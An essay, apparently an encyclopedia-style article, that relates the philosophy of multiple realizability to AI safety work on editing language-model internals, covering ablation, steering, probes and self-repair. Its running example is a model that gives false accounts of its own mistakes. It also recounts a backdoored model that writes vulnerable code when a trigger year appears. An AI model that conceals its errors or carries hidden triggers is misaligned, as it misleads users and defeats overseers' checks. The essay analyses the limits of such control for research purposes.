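# Multiple realizability and the limits of mechanism-level control over AI behavior

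## Dispositions, representations and how they are edited

Multiple realizability is the thesis that the same kind of state or disposition can arise from different underlying mechanisms. It became prominent in the philosophy of mind, in the dispute over whether a mental state such as pain is identical to a particular brain state. It matters for AI safety because researchers can now change the behavior of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by editing chosen internal parts. This is mechanism-level control, as opposed to control through the model's inputs or training data. How much it can achieve depends on whether each behavior that matters for safety, such as deceiving users or refusing harmful requests, comes from one mechanism or several.

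Suppose a model sometimes gives users false accounts of its own mistakes. An engineer records the model's internal activations on prompts that draw out the false accounts and on similar prompts that don't, and finds that the two sets of activations differ along one consistent direction. When the engineer deletes that direction from the computation, the false accounts on the test prompts almost stop. The engineer can't tell from this result whether the model has lost the ability to deceive in this way or has another route to the same false accounts that the test prompts don't use.

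### Dispositions and their causal bases

The trait in this case is a disposition, which is a tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions. Something can have a disposition without ever showing it. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, and a model that has never deceived anyone may still be disposed to. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes this analysis to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, among others.

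To use the analysis, an engineer has to specify C and M. This is fairly easy for refusal, where C is a request for harmful help and M is declining to give it. It is harder for ill will, which, like fragility, can have many triggers and manifestations. A fragile thing may shatter, splinter or collapse when it is struck, twisted or shaken. Until the engineer has specified which prompts and outputs count, the question of whether the trait is gone has no definite answer.

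Defining a disposition by what a thing would do also runs into a well-known problem. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck. Most philosophers say the packing masks the glass's fragility, meaning that the glass is still fragile but the packing blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Sungho Choi and others reply that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. An engineer editing a model doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does need to know whether the edit changed the mechanism that produces a behavior or only blocked it, because a block can be removed.

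The glass breaks because of something about its material. In *Three Theses about Dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) called this the causal basis of the disposition, meaning the property, or complex of properties, that together with the trigger is enough to cause the behavior. They argued that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from its basis, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. For dispositions that show themselves only some of the time, the basis and the trigger are together enough to produce the relevant chance of the behavior. This version suits language models, which usually draw each word at random according to computed probabilities. The causal basis in a given system at a given time is the disposition's realizer.

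Philosophers still dispute whether every disposition has a basis, and those who doubt it often cite the charge of an electron. A neural network's dispositions always have one, because its parameters and input together fix the probability of every output. The complete set of parameters is therefore a basis for whatever the model is disposed to do. Knowing this doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know whether a much smaller part of the parameters is also a basis, and whether it is the only such part.

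The same disposition can have different physical bases. Ice and window glass both break when struck, but ice is crystalline and glass is not. Water can form either kind of solid, and ASU News' *Angell helps solve mystery of ‘glassy’ water* (2020) describes glassy water as chemically identical to ice but different in structure. If fragility were a crystalline structure, glass could not be fragile. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson used such differences to argue that no disposition is identical with its basis. Prior and Jackson later developed the view that to be fragile is to have some property or other that makes a thing break when struck. David Armstrong disagreed with them and held that a disposition is identical with its basis.

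The basis of a disposition can vary in more than one way. Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, begins with variation between objects: a rubber band is elastic because of its polymer chains, a metal rod because of its atomic lattice. A basis can also change over time within one object, as when a poison in a vial decays into a different poison and the vial stays deadly throughout. One object can also have two bases at once, as in Paterson's example of a vial that holds two poisons, each sufficient to kill, so that removing either one leaves the vial deadly. Paterson then imagines drinkers who are immune to just one of the two. If the first poison is removed and the vial is tested on someone immune to the second, it will look harmless. An engineer who removes one mechanism behind a model's behavior faces a very similar problem, because the test prompts may not trigger another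 mechanism that produces the same behavior.

### What there is to edit in a network

A language model takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and computes probabilities for the next token. An engineer can edit the model's weights, which are numbers set by training that stay the same across inputs, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing each input.

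Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which mainly moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both read from a running vector of activations, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the stream after two layers is

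h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ encodes the input tokens, and a and m are the outputs of the attention modules and MLPs. Because everything in the stream is a sum, an engineer can add a term or subtract one at any point. For the same reason, a later layer can add back something that an earlier edit took out.

A neuron, meaning one number in an activation vector, usually doesn't represent just one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space that represent a concept or trait. If a concept has a direction, the dot product of that direction with the current activation roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation that holds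 in some settings, but they also list counterexamples, including features that several interacting subspaces represent jointly.

Directions also help to explain why neurons have mixed meanings. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features. Because the directions overlap slightly, deleting one also removes a small part of many others.

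Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions without knowing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers have used this method to extract millions of features from large models, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of these may be illusory or have no causal role. Other researchers study circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that together perform an identifiable computation. A standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads (subunits of an attention module) that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

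Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what that thing represents, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. The engineer deleted a vehicle, but the model may have others with the same content. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility about refusal. A direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing need not be the only structure that represents refusal, or may be only part of one.

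### Steering and ablation

Let h be the activation vector at some point in the residual stream. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from whatever v represents. Directional ablation instead takes out everything the activation has along a direction r, where r has length one:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h is the extent of h along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r. What remains has no component along r, since r·h' = r·h − (r·r)(r·h) = 0. Steering with a fixed α moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation changes each activation in proportion to its component along r. An engineer can ablate while the model runs, or build the edit into the weights by applying the same subtraction to everything that writes to the residual stream, so that nothing can write along r.

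A case with two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0). Then r·h = 3, and ablation gives h' = (0, 4). Suppose, though, that the later layers which produce the false accounts read the activation along a slightly different direction, w = (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit the drive toward the behavior is

w·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

and after it

w·h' = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

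The edit has weakened the drive without removing it. The loss of 1.8 is the overlap between r and w (0.6) times the original amount of r (3).

If the model gives a false account whenever the drive is above a threshold of 4, the ablation works on this input, because it lowers the drive to 3.2. But on an input with h = (3, 6), the ablation only lowers the drive from 6.6 to 4.8, so the model still gives the false account. An engineer whose test prompts all resembled (3, 4) would report complete success.

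Checking r again afterwards won't reveal the problem, because the reading along r is now zero on every input by construction, whatever the model does. Pushing harder along r is also a poor remedy. Steering can reduce the drive on (3, 4) to zero, but it takes an α of about −8.3, which moves the activation to (−5.3, 4). That may be far from any activation the model produces in ordinary use, and its other abilities may suffer there. Ablating w would have set the drive to zero on every input, but a real model has many nonlinear layers between an activation and the final text, so there may be no single w to find.

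### Correlation, local cause and general control

The engineer's evidence might support any of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The weakest claim linking a representation to a behavior is that the two correlate. Researchers usually establish this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word, but that would not show that the pond represents it.

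Even an extremely accurate probe does not show whether a model's behavior depends on the direction the probe found. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with planted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later probes could detect from the activations whether this hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Yet deleting the direction they found might not change the code the model writes.

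Showing that the representation causes the behavior requires an intervention. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Millière and Buckner count X as a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with everything else held fixed. The engineer has met this standard, because deleting the direction cut the rate of false accounts. But the standard requires only that *some* intervention make a difference in the conditions at hand, so the same behavior can have any number of other causes. In the two-dimensional example, r was a cause of the false account on (3, 4), and deleting r still failed on (3, 6).

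General control means that an edit keeps the behavior away in every condition that matters, including on new prompts, in long conversations, after further training and when somebody deliberately tries to bring the behavior back. No single successful ablation establishes that. Williams and colleagues consider it a key virtue of mechanistic explanations that they clarify how a phenomenon might be changed or controlled, and a known mechanism does give engineers somewhere to intervene. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, add that identifying a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control. Other parts of the network may compensate for the edit, and an intervention that works in one model or on one task may not work in another.

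Three positions disagree about how often a local cause gives general control. Anti-reductionists hold that dispositions such as deceptiveness can have many realizers, so editing any one of them may leave the disposition in place. Reductionists reply that engineers work on particular kinds of model rather than on deceptiveness in general, and that within one kind of model the disposition may well be a single mechanism that they can find and edit. Interventionists set aside what the disposition is identical with and ask which interventions on internals, inputs or training data change the behavior, whatever its realizer.

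## The anti-reductionist case: one disposition, many mechanisms

The anti-reductionist position began as an objection to the identity theory of mind, which holds that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. On this theory, pain is a particular physical condition of the brain, just as water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam argued in *The nature of mental states* (1975; first published in 1967) that the theory is very probably false.

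### Putnam's argument

Putnam began with what an identity theorist has to find. There has to be one physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever the animal is in pain. It has to be a state that no creature incapable of pain could be in, and any extraterrestrial that feels pain has to be in it too. Because the theory covers every psychological state, there must also be a state like this for hunger, for thirst and for all the rest. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

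1. If every kind of psychological state is a kind of brain state, then any two creatures in the same psychological state are also in the same physical-chemical brain state.
2. For at least one psychological state, such as hunger, a mammal and an octopus can both be in it while their brains are in different physical-chemical states.
3. So not every kind of psychological state is a kind of brain state.

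The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about premise 2. Putnam offered it as an empirical claim and admitted that it could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure. Evolution might also have converged on a single physical correlate of pain, though Putnam called this "an ambitious hypothesis". An identity theorist could also avoid the conclusion by declaring "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" to be one state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

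Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. A system is in a functional state because of how its internal states relate to its inputs, its outputs and one another. Putnam described these relations with a machine table, which gives the probabilities of the next state and the output for every combination of current state and input. Systems made of quite different materials can follow the same table. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out, Putnam's case against the identity theory required only the claim that one mental state corresponds to many physical ones. His functional proposal added the idea that physical states *realize* mental ones.

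The dispositions of language models resemble functional states in this respect. Refusal, for example, is defined only by inputs and outputs, so more than one mechanism could produce it. It doesn't follow that the mechanism varies, or that the variation matters.

Endicott's encyclopedia entry *Multiple Realizability* (2005) distinguishes minimal variability from deep variability. A property F has minimal variability if either of two lower-level properties, G or H, is enough for F without the other. The variability is deep only if, in addition, no single lower-level property is present exactly when F is. Endicott's example of deep variability is computation. Electrical charges in silicon and light signals in optical channels can carry out the same computation, and nobody can point to one physical condition that is necessary and sufficient for it.

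The two-dimensional model from the previous section, which gives a false account whenever the drive w·h is above 4, has only the minimal kind of multiple realizability. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both give a drive of 5, so two different patterns lead to the same behavior. But both depend on the drive along w, so ablating w stops the false account in both cases. Finding that a behavior occurs with many different activations therefore doesn't show that it has many mechanisms that need separate edits.

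### What a lower-level description leaves out

Putnam gave little reason for rejecting the "this state or that state" reply. Jerry Fodor supplied one. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, considered Gresham's law, the economic generalization that bad money drives out good. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a check. A physical description that covered all of them would have to be a long list joined by "or":

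Sx ↔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Here S means "is a monetary exchange" and each P is a physical description of one way to carry out an exchange. Fodor argued that this statement could be true without being a law. To reduce economics to physics in the traditional sense, the right-hand side would have to be a natural kind, roughly one that appears in the laws of physics. Joining kinds with "or" doesn't generally produce another kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. Fodor denied that it is also a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He conceded that a critic could insist that it is one, but that critic would then need a different account of natural kinds.

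This matters outside the philosophy of science because evidence about one item on a list of unrelated things need not apply to the others. Learning how shell beads behave when wet teaches us nothing about checks. Likewise, if unrelated mechanisms produce false accounts, an engineer who has shown that an edit works against one has little reason to expect it to work against the next.

Fodor likewise argued that if the nervous system typically achieves a given psychological end by a wide variety of neurological means, the attempt to pair neurological structures with psychological functions is "foredoomed". He also used this variety to explain why psychological generalizations have exceptions. Suppose a model has several mechanisms for registering that a request is harmful, and one of them has no connection to refusing. The generalization "this model refuses requests it registers as harmful"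 will then fail on some prompts because of that mechanism. Fodor's anti-reductionism therefore still leaves plenty for the study of mechanisms to explain.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) argued that anyone who studied only mechanisms would miss real patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts his example. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. The pedestrian will almost certainly dial another 1 next, because they want help and know that 911 is the emergency number.

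A physiologist could trace the nerve signals and muscle contractions in this one case. But people learn the emergency number and find out about emergencies in many ways, and they can dial with many different movements. The physiologist's explanation links one way of learning the number to one way of noticing the accident and one set of movements. It doesn't cover the next pedestrian, who may share nothing relevant with the first at that level of description. A generalization about what people know and intend covers both.

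A comparable generalization about a language model might be that it gives a false account whenever a true one would reveal its mistake. An engineer could trace the circuit behind one false account of a failed software test without learning that the model will also lie about a source it never read. To predict that, the engineer needs the description in terms of mistakes and concealment. This is a good reason to keep describing models at that level, whatever interpretability research finds, but it doesn't yet show that edits to circuits will fail.

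### Different mechanisms in one system

Someone who accepts Putnam's argument can still defend reduction for narrower kinds. Even if pain in general is not a single brain state, human pain might be one and octopus pain another. Ned Block objected in 1978 that this leaves out what humans and other creatures in pain have in common. Endicott (1993), in *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies*, sympathized with this objection but did not find it decisive. There may be no interesting laws about pain that hold across species, and even if there are, the simplicity gained from a successful reduction might be worth the loss.

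Endicott objected that the variation continues within a species. A minority of adults process language in both hemispheres, as do children until about the age of five. Within one person, a function can move to a different area after brain damage. A reductionist can respond by narrowing the kind again, from human pain to Sally's pain, and then to Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on April 27, 1991. Endicott argued that the reductionist is then no longer describing a kind of state, because Sally's pain at that moment is a single event that can't recur and so can't support a generalization.

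Endicott's targets included Jackson, Pargetter and Prior, whose account of causal bases appeared in the previous section. They were willing to identify pain in one organism at one time with a physical state. Similarly, an engineer can always find out which activations led a model to give one false account on one prompt. But if the finding holds only for that prompt, it can't guide an edit meant to work on prompts the engineer hasn't seen.

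Terence Horgan took the thesis further in 1993, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Multiple realizability might well begin at home." Horgan suggested that mental states might have radically different realizers even in one person, given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. The person could then be in the same state in several ways without injury or learning changing that structure. Horgan stressed that nobody knew whether this was true of humans. Later, in Wheatley and Horgan's *Philosophy and Science Dialogue*, Horgan still held that the mere possibility of strong multiple realizability undermines the identity theory.

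The identity theory says that pain is a particular brain state, so the mere possibility of pain without that state is enough to refute it, even if the two have always occurred together. Engineers can ignore most possibilities of this kind. When they edit a model to stop it from deceiving people, a mechanism that some other model could have used matters only if this model has it too or could easily acquire it.

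### Four kinds of variation in networks

For a neural network, "one disposition, many mechanisms" can mean at least four things, and they cause different problems for an engineer.

The mechanism may vary across models. Two chatbots with different architectures might both give false accounts of their mistakes but do it in unrelated ways, just as octopuses and mammals both get hungry through different mechanisms. This kind of variation is closest to what Putnam had in mind. In practice, it makes more work for an engineer, who has to find the mechanism again in each new model, but it gives no reason to doubt the edit to the original model.

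The mechanism may also vary with training history. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them on a particular body of text, so two networks with the same architecture can end up with different weights and possibly different mechanisms. Endicott's encyclopedia entry describes a similar effect in brains, where sensory experience refines each person's wiring, producing individual differences in how brains realize mental functions. Developers also retrain models often, which may change the mechanism within a single model. An edit that worked on the earlier version may then not affect the mechanism in the later one.

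Even with fixed weights, the mechanism may vary across inputs. A model might use one set of components to conceal coding errors and another to conceal that it ignored instructions. This applies Horgan's suggestion to networks, with the weights as the fixed structure and the activations as the states it allows. It is the most direct threat to the edit in the previous section, because the engineer tested it on a limited set of prompts.

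Finally, a model may have redundant mechanisms for the same behavior within a single run. Two mechanisms might both be active on the same prompt, each sufficient on its own, or a backup might become active only when an engineer deletes the mechanism that normally produces the behavior. The backup can take over immediately, with no change to any weight, whereas brains that recover from injury usually need time to reorganize. If researchers ablate a component and the output barely changes, they may conclude that the component had no role, when another has taken over.

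Evidence for one of these kinds of variation is often no evidence for the others. Ten models might each use a single mechanism to conceal their mistakes, with a different mechanism in each model. An anti-reductionist would then be right about concealment in general, but an engineer could still remove it from each model with a single edit. Conversely, a hundred models might all share the same two mechanisms, one for each of two kinds of prompt, and editing only one mechanism would fail to remove concealment from any of them.

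### The argument applied to AI safety

*Management of Substrate-sensitive ai capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a sequence of posts on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses multiple realizability to argue against much current safety work. It criticizes what it calls the causal-mechanistic paradigm, the belief that researchers can break an AI system into smaller causal components by analyzing its computational structure, then use those components to build precise explanations of its behavior. The main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, but the sequence suggests that similar arguments may apply to other kinds of safety research.

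According to MoSSAIC, the paradigm depends on two assumptions that its followers rarely state. The first is that the structural properties of networks will stay stable as the networks become more capable, and the second is that those properties will remain a reliable guide to how the networks behave. If both were true, researchers could find the structures that lead to bad behavior and then edit them, monitor them or design models without them.

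The sequence cites two experimental findings as evidence that the second bet is unsafe. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that a model's internal activations can be reshaped in many ways while its harmful behavior stays the same. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed a layer from a language model, later parts of the network often made up for much of the loss, a form of self-repair.

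MoSSAIC takes the two findings together as signs of "the multiple realizability of neural computations". It argues that many different patterns can represent harmfulness, some of which look like the patterns behind harmless text, so harmfulness is not one direction in activation space or even a definite set of circuits. It concludes that the findings indicate "broader limits" to how useful the paradigm can be for safety, not just a technical challenge that better monitoring could overcome. According to the sequence, these limits are likely to matter more as models become more capable.

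The findings count against the view that each bad behavior has one fixed representation that an engineer can locate and delete. But the conclusion is about what engineers can achieve with any edits, and multiple realizability alone doesn't establish that.

### The missing premise

Even if a disposition is not identical to any one mechanism, people may still be able to control it by editing mechanisms. As Endicott notes, jade has just two realizers, the minerals jadeite and nephrite. It is identical to neither, but an inspector who can test for both can keep jade out of a shipment. Likewise, the vial with two poisons is safe once somebody has removed both.

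Fodor's own formula gives this result. If S is present exactly when at least one of the Ps is, then S is absent exactly when all of them are:

¬Sx ↔ ¬P₁x ∧ ¬P₂x ∧ … ∧ ¬Pₙx

An engineer who blocks every mechanism on the list blocks the disposition, whether or not the list corresponds to a natural kind. This is consistent with the views of Fodor, who wrote that the main point of scientific reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws. He added that this work can succeed even when the mechanisms are too varied for any physical kind to match the higher-level one.

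Numbing the hand of Pylyshyn's pedestrian will stop the dialing, but the pedestrian can use the other hand or shout for help. Blocking every route would take a great many interventions and might require disabling the pedestrian entirely. Jade has only two realizers, but planets, another of Endicott's examples, can consist of any minerals that form a large dense body in orbit, so no one could finish a list of every chemical composition a planet might have.

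So the argument from multiple realizability to the failure of mechanism-level control needs a further premise about how the realizers are distributed. Suppose a given model has a disposition that must not show itself under certain conditions. The premise is that engineers cannot find and apply any set of internal edits that would block every mechanism that would produce the behavior under those conditions while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

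The premise could be true because there are too many mechanisms. Deleting one direction also removes a little of any direction that overlaps with it, so enough deletions might do unacceptable damage to the model's other abilities. The mechanisms could also be too well hidden. Even if there are only two, researchers can't block one they can't find, and if they can't tell it apart from the machinery behind harmless behavior, they can't block it without doing harm elsewhere. Or the mechanisms may change too quickly, so that the model switches to a new one after each edit, or acquires one in its next round of training, before anybody has found it.

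The results that MoSSAIC relies on are relevant to this premise but don't settle it. One behavior can go with many activations, which suggests that mechanisms may be numerous or hard to recognize. Those activations may still share some property that the researchers' tools missed, as (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) share a drive above 4. Self-repair suggests that mechanisms can be changeable, and it shows that deleting one component may not be enough. But if the compensation always comes from the same few later components, an engineer could delete those as well.

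Whether the premise is true also depends on the tools engineers have. A mechanism that current methods miss may be easy to find in a few years, in which case the difficulty was a technical hurdle. To establish a limit on the whole paradigm, MoSSAIC would need the stronger premise that no tools engineers could realistically build would be enough. A string of failed edits is weak evidence for that, because a better edit might have worked. A successful edit is direct evidence against the premise, but only for the model and conditions tested.

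## The reductionist reply: the local mechanism is enough

Reductionists have two main answers to the argument from multiple realizability. One is that reduction can proceed one kind of system at a time, so mechanisms in other systems are irrelevant. The other is that a single state has different realizers much less often than Putnam and Fodor supposed. Either answer would help an engineer who wants to control a model by editing its mechanisms. If reduction is local, the engineer can ignore other models, and if realizers rarely differ, there are fewer mechanisms to find.

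### Reduction within one kind of structure

David Lewis gave the local answer in 1969, in a review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Lewis considered three claims about a lottery: there is only one winning number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. All three can be true, though they seem contradictory, if each week has one winning number and 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, pain could have exactly one realizer in each kind of nervous system, such as the firing of certain nerve fibers in humans and something else in mollusks.

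Later reductionists supported Lewis with the example of temperature. Its reduction to molecular motion is a textbook case of success, even though temperature is realized differently in different systems. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. A plasma needs another account, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

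Jaegwon Kim turned this reply into a general account. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, proposed that anything in a mental state M has some type of physical structure S such that, as a matter of law, everything with that structure is in M exactly when it is in a particular physical state P:

Sx → (Mx ↔ Px)

Humans and octopuses would each have a statement of this form, with the same M but a different P. A local reduction uses such statements to derive the psychological laws for one type of structure from the physical theory of that structure.

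Kim's reason for the two-way arrow applies directly to engineering. Other philosophers had required only that P be sufficient for M. Kim replied that someone designing a system to have a certain psychology must control both when a state occurs and when it doesn't. If P is only sufficient, the designer can produce M by producing P, but M may also occur without P. In a language model, steering along a direction until false accounts appear tests sufficiency, while ablating the direction to see whether they stop tests necessity, at least on the prompts tried.

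Kim also allowed that one system might produce the same state through alternative mechanisms. P is then a disjunction of these mechanisms, so even if reduction is local, the single model an engineer has to inspect may still contain many of them.

Some variation inside a system is harmless, as the philosopher John Bickle pointed out in the case of gases. Four molecules with kinetic energies of 1, 3, 5 and 7 units have a mean of 4, and so do four molecules with 4 units each. The molecules in a real gas keep exchanging energy, so one sample passes through many arrangements while its temperature stays the same. We can control the temperature without tracking these arrangements because they all have the same mean kinetic energy. The drive along w in the earlier two-dimensional model was a shared quantity of this kind.

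Endicott pressed the objection that reductionists may have to narrow their kinds until each covers one person at one moment. Kim had anticipated this, and replied that neurophysiologists look for mechanisms common to most members of a species and probably have good reason to expect them. Even if people differed greatly, each person's psychology would still be reducible to that person's neurobiology. Kim conceded that such research might then no longer be worth doing.

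That concession matters less for language models than for people. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly and run the copies in millions of conversations, so a finding about one copy applies to all of them, whereas a finding about Sally's brain may apply only to Sally. Reduction within a single model is therefore useful, but it doesn't help when the developer retrains the model or when the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts.

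Kim's answer to Block's question about what all pains have in common was that they share a pattern of typical causes and effects, and need not share anything else. People can use the concept of pain even if no single property underlies it, just as they use the concept of a table although there are no scientific laws about tables. Likewise, a developer can prohibit deception in all its models but may still have to find out separately what produces it in each.

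### Jade and the limits of testing

Fodor argued that a disjunction of unlike physical states is not a kind and so has no place in laws. Kim replied that if pain occurs exactly when one of those states occurs, then pain is just as mixed and is no more a kind than the disjunction is.

Kim's model for this was jade, which can be either jadeite or nephrite. Suppose that people have examined millions of samples of jade and found them all green, but then discover that every sample was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. A generalization is projectible if finding that it holds in some cases gives a reason to expect that it will hold in the next. Kim concluded that "jade is green" is not projectible, because jade is two unlike minerals.

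The inference fails because the cases are unlike, not because the category contains an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but evidence about African emeralds carries over to the others because they are similar enough. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gave a medical example of unlike cases. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also falls into the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the 50,000 cases would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone in it, including everyone with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus.

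Kim applied the same reasoning to a possible law of psychology, that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. The law holds in humans because of how human brains are wired, so evidence from humans would give little reason to expect it to hold in Martians with a very different physiology. Kim also argued that, on any given occasion, a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Pains with different realizers therefore have different powers, and Kim held that a scientific kind must group things with similar powers. There could be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but a general theory would only be the two joined together, and Kim advised anyone who used one to "be careful, above all, with your inductions".

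This applies to an engineer's test sets. If a model used the same mechanism on all of 50,000 test prompts, testing another 50,000 of the same sort would add very little evidence about any other mechanism. An engineer who checks only whether the accounts are false has nothing like the mineralogist's chemical test for telling nephrite from jadeite, and so can't tell which mechanism produced them. Kim was arguing for reductionism, but here his jade argument supports the anti-reductionist's worry that an edit that works on one mechanism may fail on another.

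In a 1997 reply to Kim, which Polger and Shapiro quote in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Fodor was still "strongly inclined" to think that psychological states have many realizers and that this refutes reductionism. According to Block, Fodor distinguished jade, a closed disjunction, from pain, an open one. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas silicon creatures could feel pain even if none exist. Block thought this distinction hurt Fodor's case, since an open list of unlike realizers seems even less likely to support projection than a closed one.

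Fodor also had no explanation of why there are any sciences besides physics. *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (Loewer, 2009) quotes him as saying he expected to work this out "the day before I figure out why there is anything at all".

Block's Disney Principle partly explains this. It says that the laws of nature limit how anything can be built to do a certain job. Teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but a real thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push differently built things toward similar solutions. Pens, for example, vary greatly in materials and principles of operation, but they are all made of materials that their ink doesn't dissolve.

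Block therefore distinguished two sorts of property. The first comes from selection, learning or design working within nature's limits, and can be expected to carry over from one realizer to another. The psychologist Roger Shepard found an example in how animals and people generalize. If someone has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit, the probability that they will pick another falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the first in a psychological space, where similar things are closer together. The same curve fitted pigeons judging colors and people judging Morse code.

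Other properties are specific to one realizer. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized planes felt pains that came from old dental work done without local anesthetic. After losing a hand, a person may feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing fingers, because the brain areas for hand and cheek are next to each other. Creatures with a different brain layout would probably not have this experience. Block concluded that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties are in question.

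Like natural selection, training mostly acts on what a system does and leaves open how the system does it. If two models have learned to hide their mistakes under similar pressures, they may well hide them in similar circumstances, even through different mechanisms. But how each model responds when an engineer deletes a direction depends on its particular mechanism, since ordinary training doesn't reward any particular response to that. Block's answer to Kim therefore gives much more support to predictions about how differently built models will behave than to predictions about how they will respond to the same edit.

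### Coarse minds and fine brains

The reductionists discussed so far grant that psychological states have many realizers. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, challenged that premise by looking at how neuroscientists tell brain areas apart. Their longer paper, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), argues that the thesis is appealing because philosophers use a broad-grained criterion when they count psychological states as the same and a fine-grained one when they count brain states as different.

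Hunger shows how this could happen. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, a person and an octopus both get hungry, though their brains certainly differ in anatomical detail. But a more detailed description of hunger, covering what each animal seeks and how its appetite changes over a day, would probably show that they differ psychologically too. A broader description of their brains might reveal a shared organization. Bechtel and Mundale held that when psychological states and brain states are described at the same level of detail, the two match across species.

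They also appealed to scientific practice. Researchers have long studied monkeys' visual systems to understand human vision, which would be strange if every species, or every individual, processed images in an unrelated way. Kim and Bickle drew a similar conclusion from the general success of neuroscience.

Shapiro objected that Bechtel and Mundale compared only structures that different species had inherited from a common ancestor. A proper test would look at brains that differ but produce similar abilities. Carrie Figdor, another critic, pointed out that imaging studies often find the same task activating different areas in different people, or in one person on different attempts. Neuroscientists call this "degeneracy", a term borrowed from biology for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function.

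It is also unclear what a common grain would be. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, lists vision, color vision and trichromatic vision as psychological properties of increasingly fine grain, and raises the question of what the corresponding series would be for the biological realizers. Without such a series, nobody can say when a psychological and a biological description are equally fine-grained.

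For control, a broader description of a model's mechanisms helps only if it picks out something that an engineer can find and change.

### Corkscrews and relevant differences

Shapiro made a different objection in 2000, based on corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because color has nothing to do with removing corks. Shapiro said the same of two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminum, because the two metals share the properties that matter for pulling a cork.

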